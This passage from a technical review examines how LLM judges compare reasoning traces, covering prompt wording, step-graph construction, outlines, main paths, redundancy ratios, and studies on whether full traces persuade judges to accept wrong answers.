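| Micro-effectiveness | Penalise redundant statements and digressions | Ignore repetition and digressions unless they introduce an error |
| Micro-efficiency | Penalise branches that never resolve | Judge only the steps shown, and don't guess at missing ones |
| Micro-efficiency | Reward explicit justification of each transition | Don't count a justification as padding if a reader needs it |
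| Micro-efficiency | Penalise conflicting numerical attempts | Penalise repeated calculations that add nothing, whether or not the numbers agree |
| Macro-efficiency | Reward branches that hand over conclusions cleanly | Reward dropping a branch once it has served its purpose |

The replacements share one idea, which is to tell the judge what to leave out as well as what to look for. A judge that sees one definition at a time can't know that repetition counts elsewhere. A micro-effectiveness prompt along these lines might read:

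> Decide which trace's steps are more valid, or whether the traces tie. A valid step follows from the problem or from earlier steps and doesn't contradict them.
>
> Both final answers are correct, but individual steps may be wrong.
>
> [Problem, Trace 1, Trace 2]
>
> Penalize false statements, arithmetic errors, unsupported claims, and symbols that change their meaning. An error is more serious if later steps depend on it.
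>
> Ignore length, repetition, digressions and the choice of method. Other judgements cover them.
>
> In one to eight sentences, name the most serious error in each trace and the step where it occurs, or say that you found none. Choose "Tie" if neither trace has an error or if the errors are equally serious.
>
> End with "Decision:" and then "Trace 1", "Trace 2" or "Tie".

The sentence about later steps covers trace A's false line, which did no harm. The wording is untested, and it would produce more ties than the original because in many pairs with correct answers, neither trace contains a real error. More ties are a drawback for training data, since a tie yields no preference.

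### One prompt for everything

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, put all their criteria into one prompt. To train models to tell trustworthy reasoning from flawed reasoning, they used a large model, Qwen3-235B, to label pairs of traces. The judge receives the problem, the reference answer, and both traces with their answers. It assesses correctness, logical soundness, clarity and efficiency together, writes an analysis, and chooses one of four verdicts: A is better, B is better, both are equally good, or both are equally bad. It then explains its confidence and rates it from "Low" to "Very High".

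The fourth verdict, "equally bad", lets a developer set aside pairs in which neither trace is worth learning from. Under Zhang and colleagues' prompts, two elegant solutions and two rambling ones both come out as ties. The option only helps with ties, though, since the winner of a pair may also be bad. It was useful partly because Li and colleagues included wrong answers. In a sample of 10,000 verdicts, the judge called 7.4% of pairs equally bad and 2.7% equally good.

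The confidence rating adds less. Li and colleagues ran the judge eight times on each pair, kept the pairs where at least five verdicts agreed, and trained on the most confident outputs. In an enlarged version of the dataset, an average of 6.7 of the eight outputs tied for the highest confidence, so the rating barely distinguished between repeated verdicts on the same pair. It might still distinguish easy pairs from hard ones.

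To check the labels, three computer science graduate students judged 100 pairs with the same four options. Any two of them agreed on 75% to 83% of pairs. At least two students agreed on 95 pairs, and the judge matched their majority on 62 of these (65.3%). Treating both kinds of tie as one verdict raised the matches only to 64 pairs, so few of the disagreements were about the kind of tie. When both traces were correct and people called a tie, the judge tended to choose the more concise one or decide on the basis of a cosmetic difference such as notation. When both were wrong, it tended to pick the less wrong one.

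The judge's preference for concise traces, which Li and colleagues treat as one of its shortcomings, may be due more to the prompt. The students worked from written rules that the judge didn't have, including one to mark two traces "equally good" if both reached the right answer without a clear logical defect. The judge had only the four criteria, one of which was efficiency, and no rule for weighing them. A judge that preferred the more concise of two correct traces was following its prompt. With separate prompts, the same pair could correctly be judged a tie on effectiveness and a win for the more concise trace on efficiency.

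Li and colleagues mention a possible fix, a rule to prefer a tie whenever both traces reach the correct answer. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, both traces in every pair reach the correct answer, so the rule would turn almost every verdict into a tie.

### Separate prompts against a joint one

The main argument for separate prompts is the halo effect, in which a strong impression on one criterion influences the ratings on the others. Pathak and colleagues requested scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility in one prompt and got near-identical results, which looks like an example. But they did not test separate prompts for comparison.

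In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive current models judge chemistry answers, learner essays, chatbot replies and other texts, first with one criterion per request and then with the whole rubric at once. Each model gave about 5,000 verdicts per method.

| Judge | Accuracy change with whole rubric | Same, without the essays | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that changed in a plain rerun |
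|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

The accuracy changes are in percentage points. The reruns repeated the whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the texts. Of 27 comparisons between the methods, one for each judge and set of texts, only four showed a significant change in accuracy. Luna and Gemini each gained about six points with the whole rubric on the essays, Luna lost 5.3 on long answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on assistant replies. Only the two gains remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. So separate prompts did not make these judges more accurate in general. They changed the verdicts more often than chance alone would, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

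With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy on the essays rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Accuracy became more even across these traits, as one would expect if the scores on different traits moved closer together, although a general shift in how harshly Luna graded could also produce this. Rao and Callison-Burch measured whether each verdict was right, which doesn't show whether a fault on one criterion affected the verdict on another. They also used single texts rather than pairs, and ran the two methods eight days apart.

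A single overall verdict can hide real disagreements between criteria. Xiong and colleagues used pairs of reasoning solutions with two correct answers or two wrong ones, and human annotators judged each pair one criterion at a time. In 109 of the 126 pairs, different criteria had different winners, partly because Xiong and colleagues favoured such pairs when selecting the final set.

Judges still make many errors when each dimension has its own prompt. Even the strongest judges that Xiong and colleagues tested got every criterion right in only 53% of the reasoning pairs when asked about one criterion at a time. With 3.4 criteria per pair on average, that is about 83% accuracy on each criterion if the errors were independent. At least one of the four dimension verdicts is therefore likely to be wrong in many comparisons.

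The case for separate prompts therefore rests on keeping the verdicts distinct, and the evidence for that is suggestive at best. The added cost is moderate: Rao and Callison-Burch calculate that judging the whole rubric at once would have saved 36% of DeepSeek's cost at list prices, and more for the other two. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the saving would be limited because the macro and micro dimensions need different inputs. Using one prompt for both macro dimensions and another for both micro dimensions would save some money, but the judge would then assess efficiency and effectiveness together, and those are the two verdicts it is most important to keep separate.

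## Condensing a trace into an outline and a main path

Zhang and colleagues split a trace into reasoning steps and have a language model link each step to the earlier ones it builds on. They summarise the resulting step graph to get the outline and trim it to get the main path. Both are meant to show how the trace branches, doubles back and converges, which is hard to see in thousands of words of running text. The next section covers whether this leads to better verdicts.

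Edges run only from earlier steps to later ones, so the graph has no loops. If the model returns at step 9 to something it did at step 3, step 9 is a new node with step 3 as its parent. Zhang and colleagues also considered using a tree or a graph with loops. In a tree, each node has only one parent, so no step can combine two lines of reasoning. With loops, someone would have to recognise when the model has returned to an earlier state, which is difficult in free text.

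### Splitting the trace into steps

Researchers don't agree on what a reasoning step is. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways to split a trace into steps: by sentence, by paragraph, by special markers that the model inserts as it writes, and by asking a model to divide the finished text.

Zhang and colleagues first cut the trace at every blank line. This gives too many pieces, because models also use blank lines for layout. In the trace about the derivative of x³eˣ, for instance, "Second term: 3x²eʰ" is in one piece and the sentence that works out its limit is in the next. So they counted the opening words of these pieces for each of their three model families and picked by hand a few frequent words that tend to start a new step, such as "so" and "but". A piece that opens with one of these words begins a new step, and any other piece joins the step before it.

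The evidence supports splitting a trace on blank lines and then merging the pieces that belong together. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) sampled 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces and had three language models vote on whether the line of thought changed there. The models found a change at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other, but in only 2.5% and 1.0% of cases within a paragraph. Splitting on blank lines therefore misses few changes of thought, but roughly 70% of the splits separate text that belongs together.

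Merging paragraphs leaves fewer steps to process, but each step is more likely to mix different kinds of mental process, such as a derivation and a check of it, which no later stage can separate. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82.2% of paragraphs contain just one kind of mental process. On a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0%, but produced 1.63 times as many pieces.

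Splitting traces with a list of opening words seems to work reasonably well on the models the list was made for. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) splits traces at transition words such as "Therefore" and "However" and compares the boundaries with those chosen by GPT-5 Mini. Agreement was 91.5% for one small model on graduate-level science questions. But Zhang and colleagues needed a separate list for each model family, so adding a family means making a new list.

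Having a language model do the splitting avoids this but creates other problems. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that a model asked to insert step markers may put them in different places each time and may change the text as it copies it. Its method cuts at a blank line only if the preceding text ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This keeps most formulas and code in one piece and is easy to combine with the opening words.

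### Attaching each step to earlier ones

The judge then goes through the steps in order. For each one, it writes a line or two of explanation and chooses one of three labels:

- **Continue:** the step follows from the one immediately before it, which becomes its parent.
- **Backtrack:** the step restarts, revisits or rechecks something earlier, and the judge names one earlier step as its parent.
- **Merge:** the step explicitly combines results from different branches, and the judge names two or more parents.

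Phrases such as "Let me check again" suggest a backtrack, but a "however" isn't enough if the analysis goes on. A new step also suggests a backtrack if it could directly follow an earlier step without the steps in between, or if it mostly repeats those steps. If several earlier steps would fit, the judge should choose the latest. When in doubt, the judge should choose "continue", and it should rarely use "merge".

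For example, suppose trace B of the logarithm problem has six steps: the model (1) rewrites the equations, (2) multiplies them, (3) cancels wrongly, (4) identifies the contradiction, (5) starts again with substitution, and (6) reaches 33. Steps 2, 3 and 4 each continue from the step before. Step 5 could follow directly from step 1, so it is a backtrack with step 1 as its parent, and step 6 continues from step 5. The graph has a dead end, 1→2→3→4, and a branch that leads to the answer, 1→5→6.

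The edges show only where the model picked up its reasoning, so they can miss other steps that a step depends on. A step that uses an equation from ten steps earlier is still a continuation if it comes next in the same line of thought. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* captures such long-range dependencies by asking a small model about every pair of steps. The model names the type of dependency, such as inference, background knowledge or repetition, and rates its strength from 0 to 10. This captures more dependencies, but a trace with 30 steps has 435 pairs to check, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method needs only 29 decisions.

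### Limiting the candidate parents

When the judge chooses a parent, Zhang and colleagues show it only the current branch, which is the path from the first step to the most recent one, and the last step of every other branch. They leave out the other earlier steps because including them would make the prompts long and the relevant steps harder for the judge to pick out.

This reduces the number of candidates from O(n) to O(d + b), where n is the number of earlier steps, d is the length of the current branch, and b is the number of other branch ends. When the judge places step 6 of trace B, it has three candidates instead of five: steps 1 and 5 on the current branch, and step 4 at the dead end. After 40 steps, with a current branch of 12 steps and five dead ends, it would have 17 candidates instead of 40.

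The saving depends on how much the trace branches. If it doesn't branch, the current branch contains every earlier step, so the judge receives all of them. Zhang and colleagues observe that most traces are largely linear with occasional branches, so the saving may often be modest. They don't report typical values of d and b.

The restriction also rules out some connections. Suppose the model finds a useful value halfway along a branch, then makes a mistake and abandons the branch. A later step that uses the value can attach only to the end of that branch, so the mistake becomes an ancestor of the later step. The judge also can't record that the model has simply resumed an abandoned branch, because a backtrack must lead to a step on the current branch and a merge needs at least two parents. Zhang and colleagues say that most of the connections they examined were either continuations or links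 to the ends of other branches, but they give no figures.

Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the judge chooses the right parent. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) suggests this kind of task is difficult. It tested language models on finding the edges between steps and naming each relation. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.646 against manual annotations, where 1 would mean it found every edge and added no false ones. The score was 0.869 on 30 traces where the researchers corrected the model's output instead of annotating from scratch, although people correcting an existing annotation may tend to leave doubtful edges alone. Zhang and colleagues' task is easier, with three labels and a short list of candidates, so their judge's error rate is probably lower.

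They argue that errors in the graph matter less because the judge only compares traces, and does so several times in both orders. Repetition can correct a slip in one comparison, but they build each graph only once, so a misplaced step affects every repetition in the same way.

### Writing the tagged outline

Many steps have one parent and one child. Zhang and colleagues collapse each unbranched run of steps into one node, which reduces trace B to three nodes: step 1, the dead end (steps 2 to 4) and the successful branch (steps 5 and 6). A trace with no branches would become one node, however long it was.

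A language model then summarises each node in a sentence that covers its aim, its main results and its role in the trace. A tag before each sentence gives the node's number, its depth in the graph, its parents and children, and whether it is a root, branch, merge or leaf (a node with no children). The sentences follow the order of the original trace.

Zhang and colleagues print one outline in full, for the problem of inverting f(x) = ½x² ln x − ¼x² for x > 1. The answer uses the Lambert W function, where W(a) is the number z for which zeᶻ = a.

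| Node | Parent | Role | Summary (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Root, branch | f is invertible, but the inverse has no closed form |
| 1 | 0 | Leaf | Algebra won't solve the equation, so try substitution or approximation |
| 2 | 0 | Branch | Turn to the derivative to show that f is monotonic |
| 3 | 2 | Leaf | The derivative, x ln x, is positive for x > 1, so f is invertible |
| 4 | 2 | Branch | Substitution gives 2y = e^(2v+1)·v |
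| 5 | 4 | Leaf | The same equation in another form |
| 6 | 4 | Branch | This leads to x = √e·e^(W(4y/e)/2), with a numerical check |
| 7 | 6 | Leaf | A numerical estimate fails to match |
| 8 | 6 | Leaf | A better estimate gives x = 2, which confirms the formula |
| 9 | 0 | Leaf | Rewriting the equation as zeᶻ = 4y/e gives the same formula |

The outline shows that the model has the formula by node 6 but goes back to the beginning in node 9 and derives it again. A judge of macro-efficiency can see this weakness from the tags and two sentences, without reading the calculations.

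The judge's verdict also depends on how well the summaries are written. The summary of node 0 rules out a closed form and calls for an implicit or numerical treatment, while nodes 6 and 9 end with an explicit formula. These look contradictory, though they are compatible if W doesn't count as closed form. The macro-effectiveness prompt tells the judge to penalise "vague or conflicting summaries", even though the model that solved the problem didn't write them. A careless summary can therefore make a good trace lose the comparison. It would be safer to have the judge penalise only conflicts in the reasoning, and to give it the original text of any node whose summary seems inconsistent.

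The outline of a linear trace is a single sentence, with no structure to judge. It may be enough to show that the reasoning didn't digress, but it gives a judge little basis for deciding whether the argument is coherent.

### Two definitions of the main path

The main path contains original text instead of summaries, because the micro-level judge has to check individual steps. In the body of their paper, Zhang and colleagues define it as the trajectory from the first node to the one with the final answer. In the appendix, they define it as every leaf that states the final answer, plus all the ancestors of those leaves.

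The definitions can differ if a node has more than one parent or several leaves state the answer, but otherwise they agree. The appendix is more specific, so Zhang and colleagues probably used the ancestor rule. Their project page offers the data, the trained model and code for scoring and training, but doesn't mention the code for building graphs, which would show which rule they used.

Merges are rare in their data, but the derivative case has one. The graph has six nodes:

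- **Node 0:** the model recalls the definition of the derivative and writes down the function.
- **Node 1:** it expands the expression and takes the limit of each term.
- **Node 2:** it states the result and reviews its steps.
- **Node 3:** it retakes one of the limits.
- **Node 4:** it confirms the result with the product rule.
- **Node 5:** it observes that both methods agree and gives the final answer.

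Nodes 2, 3 and 4 are all parents of node 5. The ancestor rule keeps all six nodes, so the main path is the whole trace. The other definition would give a single route, most naturally 0→1→2→5.

Zhang and colleagues say that the main path leaves out side explorations and attempts at verification, but here it includes every check because the model referred to its checks in the conclusion. If node 5 had only restated the answer, the judge might well have labelled it a continuation of node 4. The main path would then probably have kept the product rule and lost node 2, which contains the derivation the problem asked for. A small change in how a model phrases its conclusion can therefore change what the judge sees. It can also make a comparison unfair, since one trace may lose its redundant checks while the other keeps them.

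In the Lambert W case, by contrast, very little of the trace may remain. If node 9 holds the final answer, its only ancestor is node 0, so the main path keeps two of the ten nodes and drops everything from the first substitution to the numerical check. If node 9 contains a full derivation, the two nodes form a short and complete solution. If it mostly summarises earlier work, the judge sees a formula without much of its justification and may wrongly call it unsupported. Either way, the path omits the proof that f is invertible (node 3).

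The main path also depends on what counts as stating the final answer. Node 8 is also a leaf, and the model confirms the formula there. If the judge counted that as stating the answer, the main path would also include nodes 2, 4, 6 and 8, giving it six nodes instead of two.

### Errors that disappear from the main path

The ancestor rule can also remove serious mistakes. In trace B, the false cancelling is in the dead end, so it isn't an ancestor of the answer, and the judge of micro-effectiveness doesn't receive it. Zhang and colleagues count that error against trace B's micro-effectiveness, but their procedure would probably delete it before the judge compares the traces.

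Trace A's false line comes in a check after the model reaches 33. The check stays if the judge labels it a continuation, because it then belongs to the same node as the answer. If the judge labels it a backtrack, it becomes a separate leaf and drops out. In the worst case, the micro-level judge would see the harmless error in trace A but not the harmful one in trace B, and would prefer trace B.

A micro-effectiveness verdict therefore covers only the steps that led to the answer. This is reasonable, but it means that mistakes made elsewhere have to appear in the outline. A one-sentence summary of trace B's dead end may well report the contradiction but omit the faulty cancelling that caused it. A developer who wants every mistake to count could also give the micro-effectiveness judge the abandoned branches, marked as abandoned.

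### The shortest effective path

*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trims a trace more strictly. To measure how much of the trace is redundant, it looks for the shortest part that still leads from the problem to a correct answer, called the shortest effective path.

Li and colleagues also begin by splitting the text at line breaks, but then have GPT-5 adjust the boundaries. To join two pieces, GPT-5 gives only their numbers, so it can't alter the text. To divide a piece, however, it has to write out the parts, so it could still change the text. GPT-5 then labels each step by its function, such as inference, verification, correction, repetition or exploring an alternative. It also finds every step that states a complete answer and checks these answers itself, except for programming problems, where Li and colleagues run the code.

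Each step gets an edge to the next one, apart from irrelevant steps, which they leave unconnected. Steps that repeat the same content become one node. Li and colleagues then add shortcuts, depending on what a later step s does to an earlier step t:

| What the model does in step s | Shortcut | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms step t | From the step before s to the step after s | The check |
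| Rejects step t | From the step before t to the step after s | Step t, the rejection and everything between |
| Corrects step t | From the step before t to s | The error and what followed from it |
| Tries an alternative to step t | From the step before t to s | The earlier attempt |

They also draw an edge back from s to t, which helps them count how often a model returns to earlier steps, but they ignore such edges when looking for paths. They list all forward routes from the start to a correct answer and sort them by number of nodes. Starting with the shortest, they use GPT-5 to check whether the answer follows from the text of each route alone. The first route to pass is the shortest effective path.

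One of their examples is a DeepSeek-R1 trace on the sum of the first nine positive multiples of 5. The model reaches 225 with one formula in steps 7 and 8, gets the same result with another formula in step 10, and concludes in step 11 that the answer is 225. It then continues to step 21, mostly adding the numbers again in different ways. The shortest effective path consists of steps 1 to 6, 10 and 11. It skips from step 6 to step 10 because step 10 is an alternative to step 7, so the model's more compact second calculation replaces its first.

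In another example, a Qwen3 model corrects itself. It is asked which weekday the 1st of a month was if the 17th is a Saturday. It miscounts in step 5, arrives at Wednesday, finds the mistake in step 16 and reaches the correct answer, Thursday, in step 23. The main path is steps 1 to 4 and 16 to 23, which leaves out the mistake, as with trace B.

The path can include unnecessary steps. Shortcuts exist only around checks, errors, rejected steps and alternatives, so the search can't skip an ordinary step that turns out to be useless. In the weekday example, the path includes two calculations of the remainder when 13 is divided by 7. That remainder would give the weekday of the 14th, but the solution needs only the remainder for the 17th.

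### The redundancy ratio

Li and colleagues express the redundancy of a trace as

R = (|V| − L) / |V|,

where |V| is the number of nodes in the graph and L is the number on the shortest effective path. R is 0 if the model needed every node, and it approaches 1 as the needed share shrinks.

The derivative case shows how much the ratio depends on the choice of path. It is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues would divide the text into smaller pieces than Zhang and colleagues' six nodes.

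| Path | Nodes kept | R |
|---|---|---|
| Node 5 with all its ancestors | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 |
| A single route to node 5 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0.33 |
| Shortest path, if node 2 counts as the answer | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 |

Node 2 arguably counts, since the model states the complete derivative there. If it does, half of the trace is redundant, including the product-rule check, though that check could earn credit under the ME² principle. A developer could give the ratio to the macro-efficiency judge as extra information, but shouldn't let it replace the judge's verdict.

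R also may not count repetition, because Li and colleagues merge repeated steps before they build the graph. In the example with the multiples of 5, eight of the 21 steps are on the path, so R is 62% if they count steps before merging. Merging leaves 16 nodes. If they count those instead, R is 50%, and repeating a step more times wouldn't raise it.

They applied the measure to 21 models from 2025 on 896 problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The average ratio ranged from 33.3% for Gemini-3-Pro to 86.5% for Qwen3-Max. For all models except Qwen3-Max, the path averaged between 7 and 13 nodes, although the whole traces averaged from 11 to 303. Models apparently need a similar number of steps to solve these problems and differ mainly in how many extra steps they add.

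Nodes vary widely in length, however, which makes comparisons between models risky. Gemini-3-Pro's traces averaged 4,160 tokens in about 11 nodes, or nearly 400 tokens per node. Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 451 tokens in about 22 nodes, or roughly 20 per node. Gemini-3-Pro has the slightly lower redundancy ratio (33.3% against 36.8%) despite using nine times as many tokens. The ratio doesn't count waste inside a node, so a model that writes long, rambling paragraphs can look efficient. Comparing the tokens on the path with the tokens in the whole trace would reduce this problem.

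### Testing whether the path is faithful

Li and colleagues tested their method by running it three times on 2,688 traces from three models. They report an overall consistency of 94.2%, which equals the average of three scores: 94.1% for the number of steps, 92.1% for the labels and 96.3% for the number of answers found. The scores for steps and answers compare only counts, so three runs that each divided a trace into 20 steps, but in different places, would get a perfect score for steps. None of the scores compares the paths themselves, so the test shows that the early stages are fairly stable, but not that the method finds the same path each time.

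Another test checked whether a path keeps the logic of the trace. GPT-5 rewrote each path as fluent text, without adding content and with the final answer hidden. From this text, the model that had written the trace reached its original answer in 95.1% of cases.

That figure is encouraging but lacks a baseline. The three models solve between 70% and 87% of the problems without help, and a shortest effective path exists only for problems that a model has already answered correctly, so the models could probably have repeated many of their answers without the path. GPT-5 may also have repaired gaps while rewriting, despite its instructions. A more informative test would compare the path with no path, and with an equally long random selection of steps from the same trace. Removing one step at a time would show whether the path contains unnecessary steps.

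The check that the answer follows from the selected steps is the part of the method most worth adopting, and Zhang and colleagues' procedure lacks it. In the Lambert W case, a judge could read nodes 0 and 9 and decide whether they contain a complete derivation. If they didn't, the developer could restore nodes 2, 4 and 6 before comparing the trace with another. The wording would need to be stricter than in Li and colleagues' prompt. They describe the check as whether the answer can be "rigorously derived" from the path, but under the prompt, any path passes if its core content "essentially leads to its final answer". A judge of micro-effectiveness needs the stricter standard because it can't tell a gap left by the trimming from a gap in the model's reasoning.

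## What changes when the judge sees the full trace

Condensing a trace takes many calls to a language model and can delete errors such as the false cancelling in trace B, so it is worth doing only if it improves the verdicts. In one direct test, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the unedited traces of 1,497 validation pairs held out of the training data. They used the same prompts, again judging each pair repeatedly in both orders, and compared the preferences with the labels from the condensed traces.

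| Full-trace verdict | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the label | 1,176 | 78.6% |
| Tie | 232 | 15.5% |
| Opposite winner | 89 | 5.9% |

Accuracy is 78.6% if ties count as errors. Non-tie accuracy, which excludes ties, is 1,176 / (1,176 + 89), or 93.0%. If each tie gets half credit, as a coin flip would earn on average, accuracy is 86.3%. This last figure is the fairest to compare with a reward model's accuracy, because a reward model scores every trace and so almost never ties.

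Zhang and colleagues take the 93% as a sign that their labels are reliable and that most pairs with a winner differ clearly in quality. They also take the ties as a sign that full text is a poor basis for comparison. They think many traces differ mainly in how the steps fit together, for example in needless branches or illogical shortcuts, which a judge can easily miss in running text.

### Whether the ties were mistakes

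A tie counts as an error here only because every label in the set names a winner. Zhang and colleagues kept only "stable non-tie preferences", which removed the ties that the condensed view had produced. Of about 130,000 comparisons, roughly 104,500 made it into the training and validation sets. If the other 25,000 or so were ties or unstable verdicts, the condensed view gave no clear winner in about 20% of pairs.

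Nobody has published the full-trace judge's verdicts on those discarded pairs. Its overall tie rate would be about 12% if it tied on none of them and about 32% if it tied on all of them. Pairs that are hard to separate with one kind of trace are probably hard to separate with the other, so the true rate is likely well above 12%. The full-trace judge may still tie more often than the condensed one, but the difference is much smaller than 232 ties against none.

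The test also doesn't measure how many verdicts would change by chance. Even for pairs selected for stable verdicts, repeating the whole procedure, including the graphs and summaries, would be expected to produce some new ties and reversals. If a second run of the condensed procedure produced 150 ties, the full text would account for only about 82 of the 232 ties.

Some of the 232 ties may not be real either. The counts for the three verdicts add up to all 1,497 pairs, so Zhang and colleagues must have included pairs with inconsistent verdicts in one of them, most likely the ties. The ties would then mix pairs whose traces the judge found equally good with pairs whose verdict changed when the order changed. Only the unstable verdicts call for more repeats or a stronger judge.

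The prompts may also have added to the ties. Both macro-level prompts tell the judge to read the summaries' header tags and discuss them in its reasons, but raw traces have no such tags. Zhang and colleagues say they applied these prompts to the raw traces and mention no changes, so the judge may have looked for the tags and called a tie when it found none.

Their explanation is still plausible, and they could test it. If running text hides structure, the extra ties should appear mostly in the two macro dimensions and on traces with several branches. The outline of a linear trace fits in one sentence, so ties between linear traces would need another explanation. They report only the overall preference, not a breakdown by dimension or graph shape.

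### The same judge on both sides

DeepSeek-V3.2 built the graphs, wrote the summaries, made the labels and then judged the full traces. If it is generally biased towards terse mathematics, it will favour the terser trace in both views, and the two sets of verdicts will agree. The 93% agreement therefore measures how consistent one judge is when its input changes, and can't be used to detect a bias that the judge has in both conditions.

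The two conditions disagreed on 321 pairs, or 21.4%, but the result does not show which was right. If the full-trace judge was right about the ties, about one label in six marks a winner between equally good traces, and the reward model was trained on those labels. If the labels were right, the full-trace judge missed about one real difference in six. It is also unclear which condition was right about the 89 reversals.

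The labels also depend on the full traces. The last prompt, which combines the four dimension verdicts, includes the "original reasoning traces" again, with an instruction to evaluate each one as a whole. So the experiment compared full traces alone with full traces plus condensed ones. This probably raised the agreement, because the judge had the full traces when it made the final decision in both conditions. It also means the result can't support replacing the full trace with a shorter version.

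Zhang and colleagues didn't test the outline and the main path separately. The outline might account for any benefit while the main path does harm by removing errors, and an overall preference can't separate these effects.

### An experiment that would settle it

A better test needs reference labels that don't depend on either view. It could run as follows:

1. Sample pairs before any filtering, so that the set includes pairs that tie in either view.
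2. Have several people read both full traces and judge each dimension, with ties allowed. They should cite the steps behind each verdict and see no machine verdicts.
3. Run the judge on full traces, on outlines alone, on main paths alone, and on the published combination, with the original traces left out of the final prompt.
4. Run it also on full traces with branch tags added, and adapt every prompt to its input.
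5. Repeat the condensed conditions from the beginning, including the graphs.
6. For each condition, report how often the judge chose each trace or a tie, against how often people did.

The tagged full trace is the most informative addition because it shows the structure without removing any text, which would separate the benefit of seeing branches from the benefit of reading less. The table in the last step matters because a judge can call a tie when one trace is better, or pick a winner when neither is. Non-tie accuracy leaves out the first error, and the second can't occur on a test set without ties.

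A smaller version would have people label the 321 disputed pairs in the existing data, mixed with undisputed ones so that they don't know which are which. If they mostly chose the label's winner in the 232 tied pairs, that would support Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but if they mostly called ties, the full-trace judge would have been right. Labeling a sample of the discarded pairs would show whether the condensed view makes the opposite mistake. Zhang and colleagues had people annotate 400 pairs, but they left ties out when calculating accuracy and don't say which view the annotators read.

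If the views proved equally accurate, the better choice would be the one that uses fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues used about 5.4 billion tokens to build graphs for 130,000 comparisons, each judged four times on each of four dimensions. That is about 2,600 tokens per verdict, or 1,300 per trace. Condensing saves tokens only if it shortens each trace by more than 1,300 tokens on average, and by somewhat more once the summaries are included. It could easily do so for traces near the 8,192-token limit, but hardly for short ones.

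### What each view hides

The main path omits the wasted effort in side branches as well as the errors. Suppose two traces contain the same successful derivation, and one also contains three failed attempts. Their main paths are identical, so the judge should call a tie on both micro dimensions. That is acceptable if the macro-level judge notices the failed attempts, but it sees only a sentence or so about each one.

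The outline's tags don't include a node's length, so the judge can't tell how many tokens a branch used. A dead end of 50 tokens and one of 2,000 both become one tagged sentence, though the second wastes forty times as many tokens. Adding a token count to each tag would fix this with almost no extra work, and it would help a judge of macro-efficiency more than any change to the prompt's wording.

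Summaries can also make weak reasoning look better. At node 5 of the Lambert W outline, the model rewrites an equation and then returns to the original form, which achieves nothing. The summary describes this as "confirming equivalent representations", which sounds like a useful check. At node 8, the summary gives an interpolated value of z ≈ 0.3874 as confirmation that x = 2. The exact value for x = 2 is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.3863. The difference is harmless, but a judge with only the summary can't tell whether it came from rounding or a faulty step.

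One advantage of rewriting is that the same model writes both outlines, so their style is much the same. The full traces keep features that rewriting largely removes, such as a confident tone, frequent use of "need" and many headings, and these may influence a judge that reacts to style.

A full trace contains all the evidence, but the judge has to find it. A short arithmetic error can be hard to spot among thousands of correct tokens, and Zhang and colleagues warn in their plain-language summary that a model may "hide small mistakes inside a long explanation". The same text that reveals a mistake can also persuade a judge that there is none.

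### Persuasion by fluent reasoning

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten judges decide whether answers were correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning trace included. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

The judges assessed Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. The first column below gives each judge's agreement with the truth. The other two come from dividing Tu and colleagues' error rates by the number of correct or wrong answers. Each cell gives the percentage without the trace, then with it.

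| Judge | Agreement with the truth | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 84 → 96 | 50 → 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 |

Qwen3-8B became far more likely to accept wrong answers when it saw the full trace. In one example from Tu and colleagues, the question is who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The answering model assigns the song to the wrong album, guesses a name, describes the person as a fan of the band, and then confirms its own guess. Each sentence follows from the one before, but the starting point is wrong, and weak judges accept the answer.

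The table only partly supports Tu and colleagues' conclusion that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence. With the traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected 44% of the correct ones, up from about 9%. Most answers in this set were wrong, so a stricter judge gains agreement even if it is no better at telling right from wrong. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1 did with the traces. Averaging the accuracy on correct answers and on wrong ones removes this effect. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 81% to 74%, DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 73% to 76%, and Qwen3-8B fell from 67% to 55%, close to chance.

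The opposite happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where 94.0% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the traces, but with them it accepted 99% of all answers. Both results show why a test of judges needs a reasonable balance of good and bad cases.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the traces, every judge, including the capable ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that this model's traces look plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

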